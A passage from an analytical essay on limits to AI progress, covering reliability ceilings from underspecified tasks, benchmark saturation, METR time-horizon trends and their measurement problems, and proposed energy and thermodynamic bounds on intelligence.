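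For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 1. Other requests leave out information that a model could get by searching a database or asking a question. If an answer rules out two of the four remaining outputs in the example, the ceiling rises to 0.75. In Majumdar's third group, which includes creative writing, the right output depends partly on taste, and more information can't settle it.

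As evidence, Majumdar applied the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues to different kinds of tests. On the mathematical tests where the leading models' scores had bunched together, the scores were nearly perfect. On most writing tests, the scores had bunched together well below the maximum.

The proof is sound, but it limits how well a model can match one particular output. Majumdar avoids this problem for programs by counting any program that passes the tests as correct. A reader may also be happy with many different poems, so the limit on pleasing the reader could be much higher than on guessing one poem. The bunched writing scores may reflect what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, which would be temporary. The ceiling applies equally to a person who receives the same request, so it does not keep AI below human level.

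A reliability ceiling can still have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a fixed share of tasks is impossible as stated, and a single mistake is enough to fail any of the others. The table combines these assumptions with the earlier formula.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Steps at 50% success, 99.9% accuracy | Steps at 80% success, 99.9% accuracy | Steps at 80% success, 99.99% accuracy |
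|---|---|---|---|
| None | 693 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 10% | 587 | 118 | 1,178 |
| 15% | 530 | 61 | 606 |
| 20% | 470 | 0 | 0 |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, cutting a model's error rate to a tenth still lets it complete possible tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success at any task length, however much its accuracy improves. But the task length at which it succeeds half the time would be only a third shorter than if every task were possible, and that length could keep growing without limit.

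### Measures with and without a maximum

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The score had doubled four times in 13 months. Another 1.3 doublings would bring it to 100%, the highest possible score, and at the same pace that would happen by about March 2027. The trend would have to end then even if AI ability kept growing for decades.

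METR's time horizon has no maximum, since tasks can be of any length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Falling pretraining loss probably explains little of this growth. Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss would halve about every 39 months if compute grew fourfold a year. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, time horizons would also double about every 39 months, but they have been doubling almost 11 times as fast.

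A measure without a maximum can still seem to stall if the test has too few hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. METR later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In March, Cotra thought her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

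The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but plausible errors could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

A steady doubling of time horizons also need not mean that ability grows at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* analyses the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but difficulty did rise with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader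 objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way temperature does. In the running-total example, the same models' accuracy per step levels off while their task length grows exponentially, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two matters before asking whether progress will stall.

Real work may also differ greatly from test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated 80% success horizon is 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart. Unclear or impossible requests could explain part of the gap, because an 80% horizon shrinks to almost nothing as their share nears a fifth. They would explain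 the slower growth only if they were becoming more common.

Progress has also been uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, so they were still below any reliability ceiling on that task, unless the people had information that the models lacked.

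### From joules to results

The argument from energy has a similar gap. Physics limits how many operations a conventional chip can perform per joule, but users care about results:

results per joule = operations per joule × results per operation

Better algorithms raise the second factor. For example, sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes 500 billion comparisons, while the best methods take about 20 million. Switching methods saves as much energy as making the chip 25,000 times as efficient, far more than the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated was still possible for conventional chips.

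Savings from better algorithms can run out. The best methods for sorting a million items are already close to the proved minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for writing a large program or designing a drug. Every such task must take some minimum energy on conventional chips, but a forecaster cannot calculate it from the energy per operation without also knowing the minimum number of operations.

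The human brain shows that some tasks can be done with much less energy. It runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026). At that power, 27 hours of work takes about half a kilowatt-hour, which a Rubin GPU uses in roughly a quarter of an hour. The comparison leaves out the rest of the body and the years a person spends learning.

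An energy ceiling could still slow AI. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, developers would have to rely on better algorithms and more electricity, which might not come fast enough to make up the difference.

### Proposed bounds on ability itself

Some researchers have tried to derive a physical limit on intelligence directly. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, starts from the Landauer limit and derives a minimum power for each unit of intelligence:

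power / intelligence ≥ kT ln 2 × F / (ατ)

F is the number of bits the hardware erases for each erasure the task requires, and τ is the length of time. The "algorithmic yield", α, is the most intelligence a system can get from each irreversible operation. Perrier gives no value for α, so the formula does not produce a number. A better algorithm can also lower the bound by raising α. The formula assumes that intelligence cannot grow faster than the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this approach applies. Perrier defines intelligence as a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1 on a fixed list of tasks, so it has a built-in maximum, like any other test.

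Takahashi and Hayashi instead derive a limit on how much a system can learn about its surroundings per joule. If the system has to reuse its memory, storing each new bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so it can learn at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. They describe this limit as far beyond current hardware. The number of bits a system has learned depends on what the researchers count as structure in its surroundings. A system that has learned a great deal may still fail to achieve a goal.

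Training today uses far more energy than this limit requires. At 16 bits per token, the estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable public text contain at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a system at the limit could learn with 14 microjoules. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips uses at least 7 × 10¹³ joules. Even if the model remembered every bit of that text, training efficiency could double another 62 times before reaching the limit. At one doubling every two years, that would take more than 120 years.
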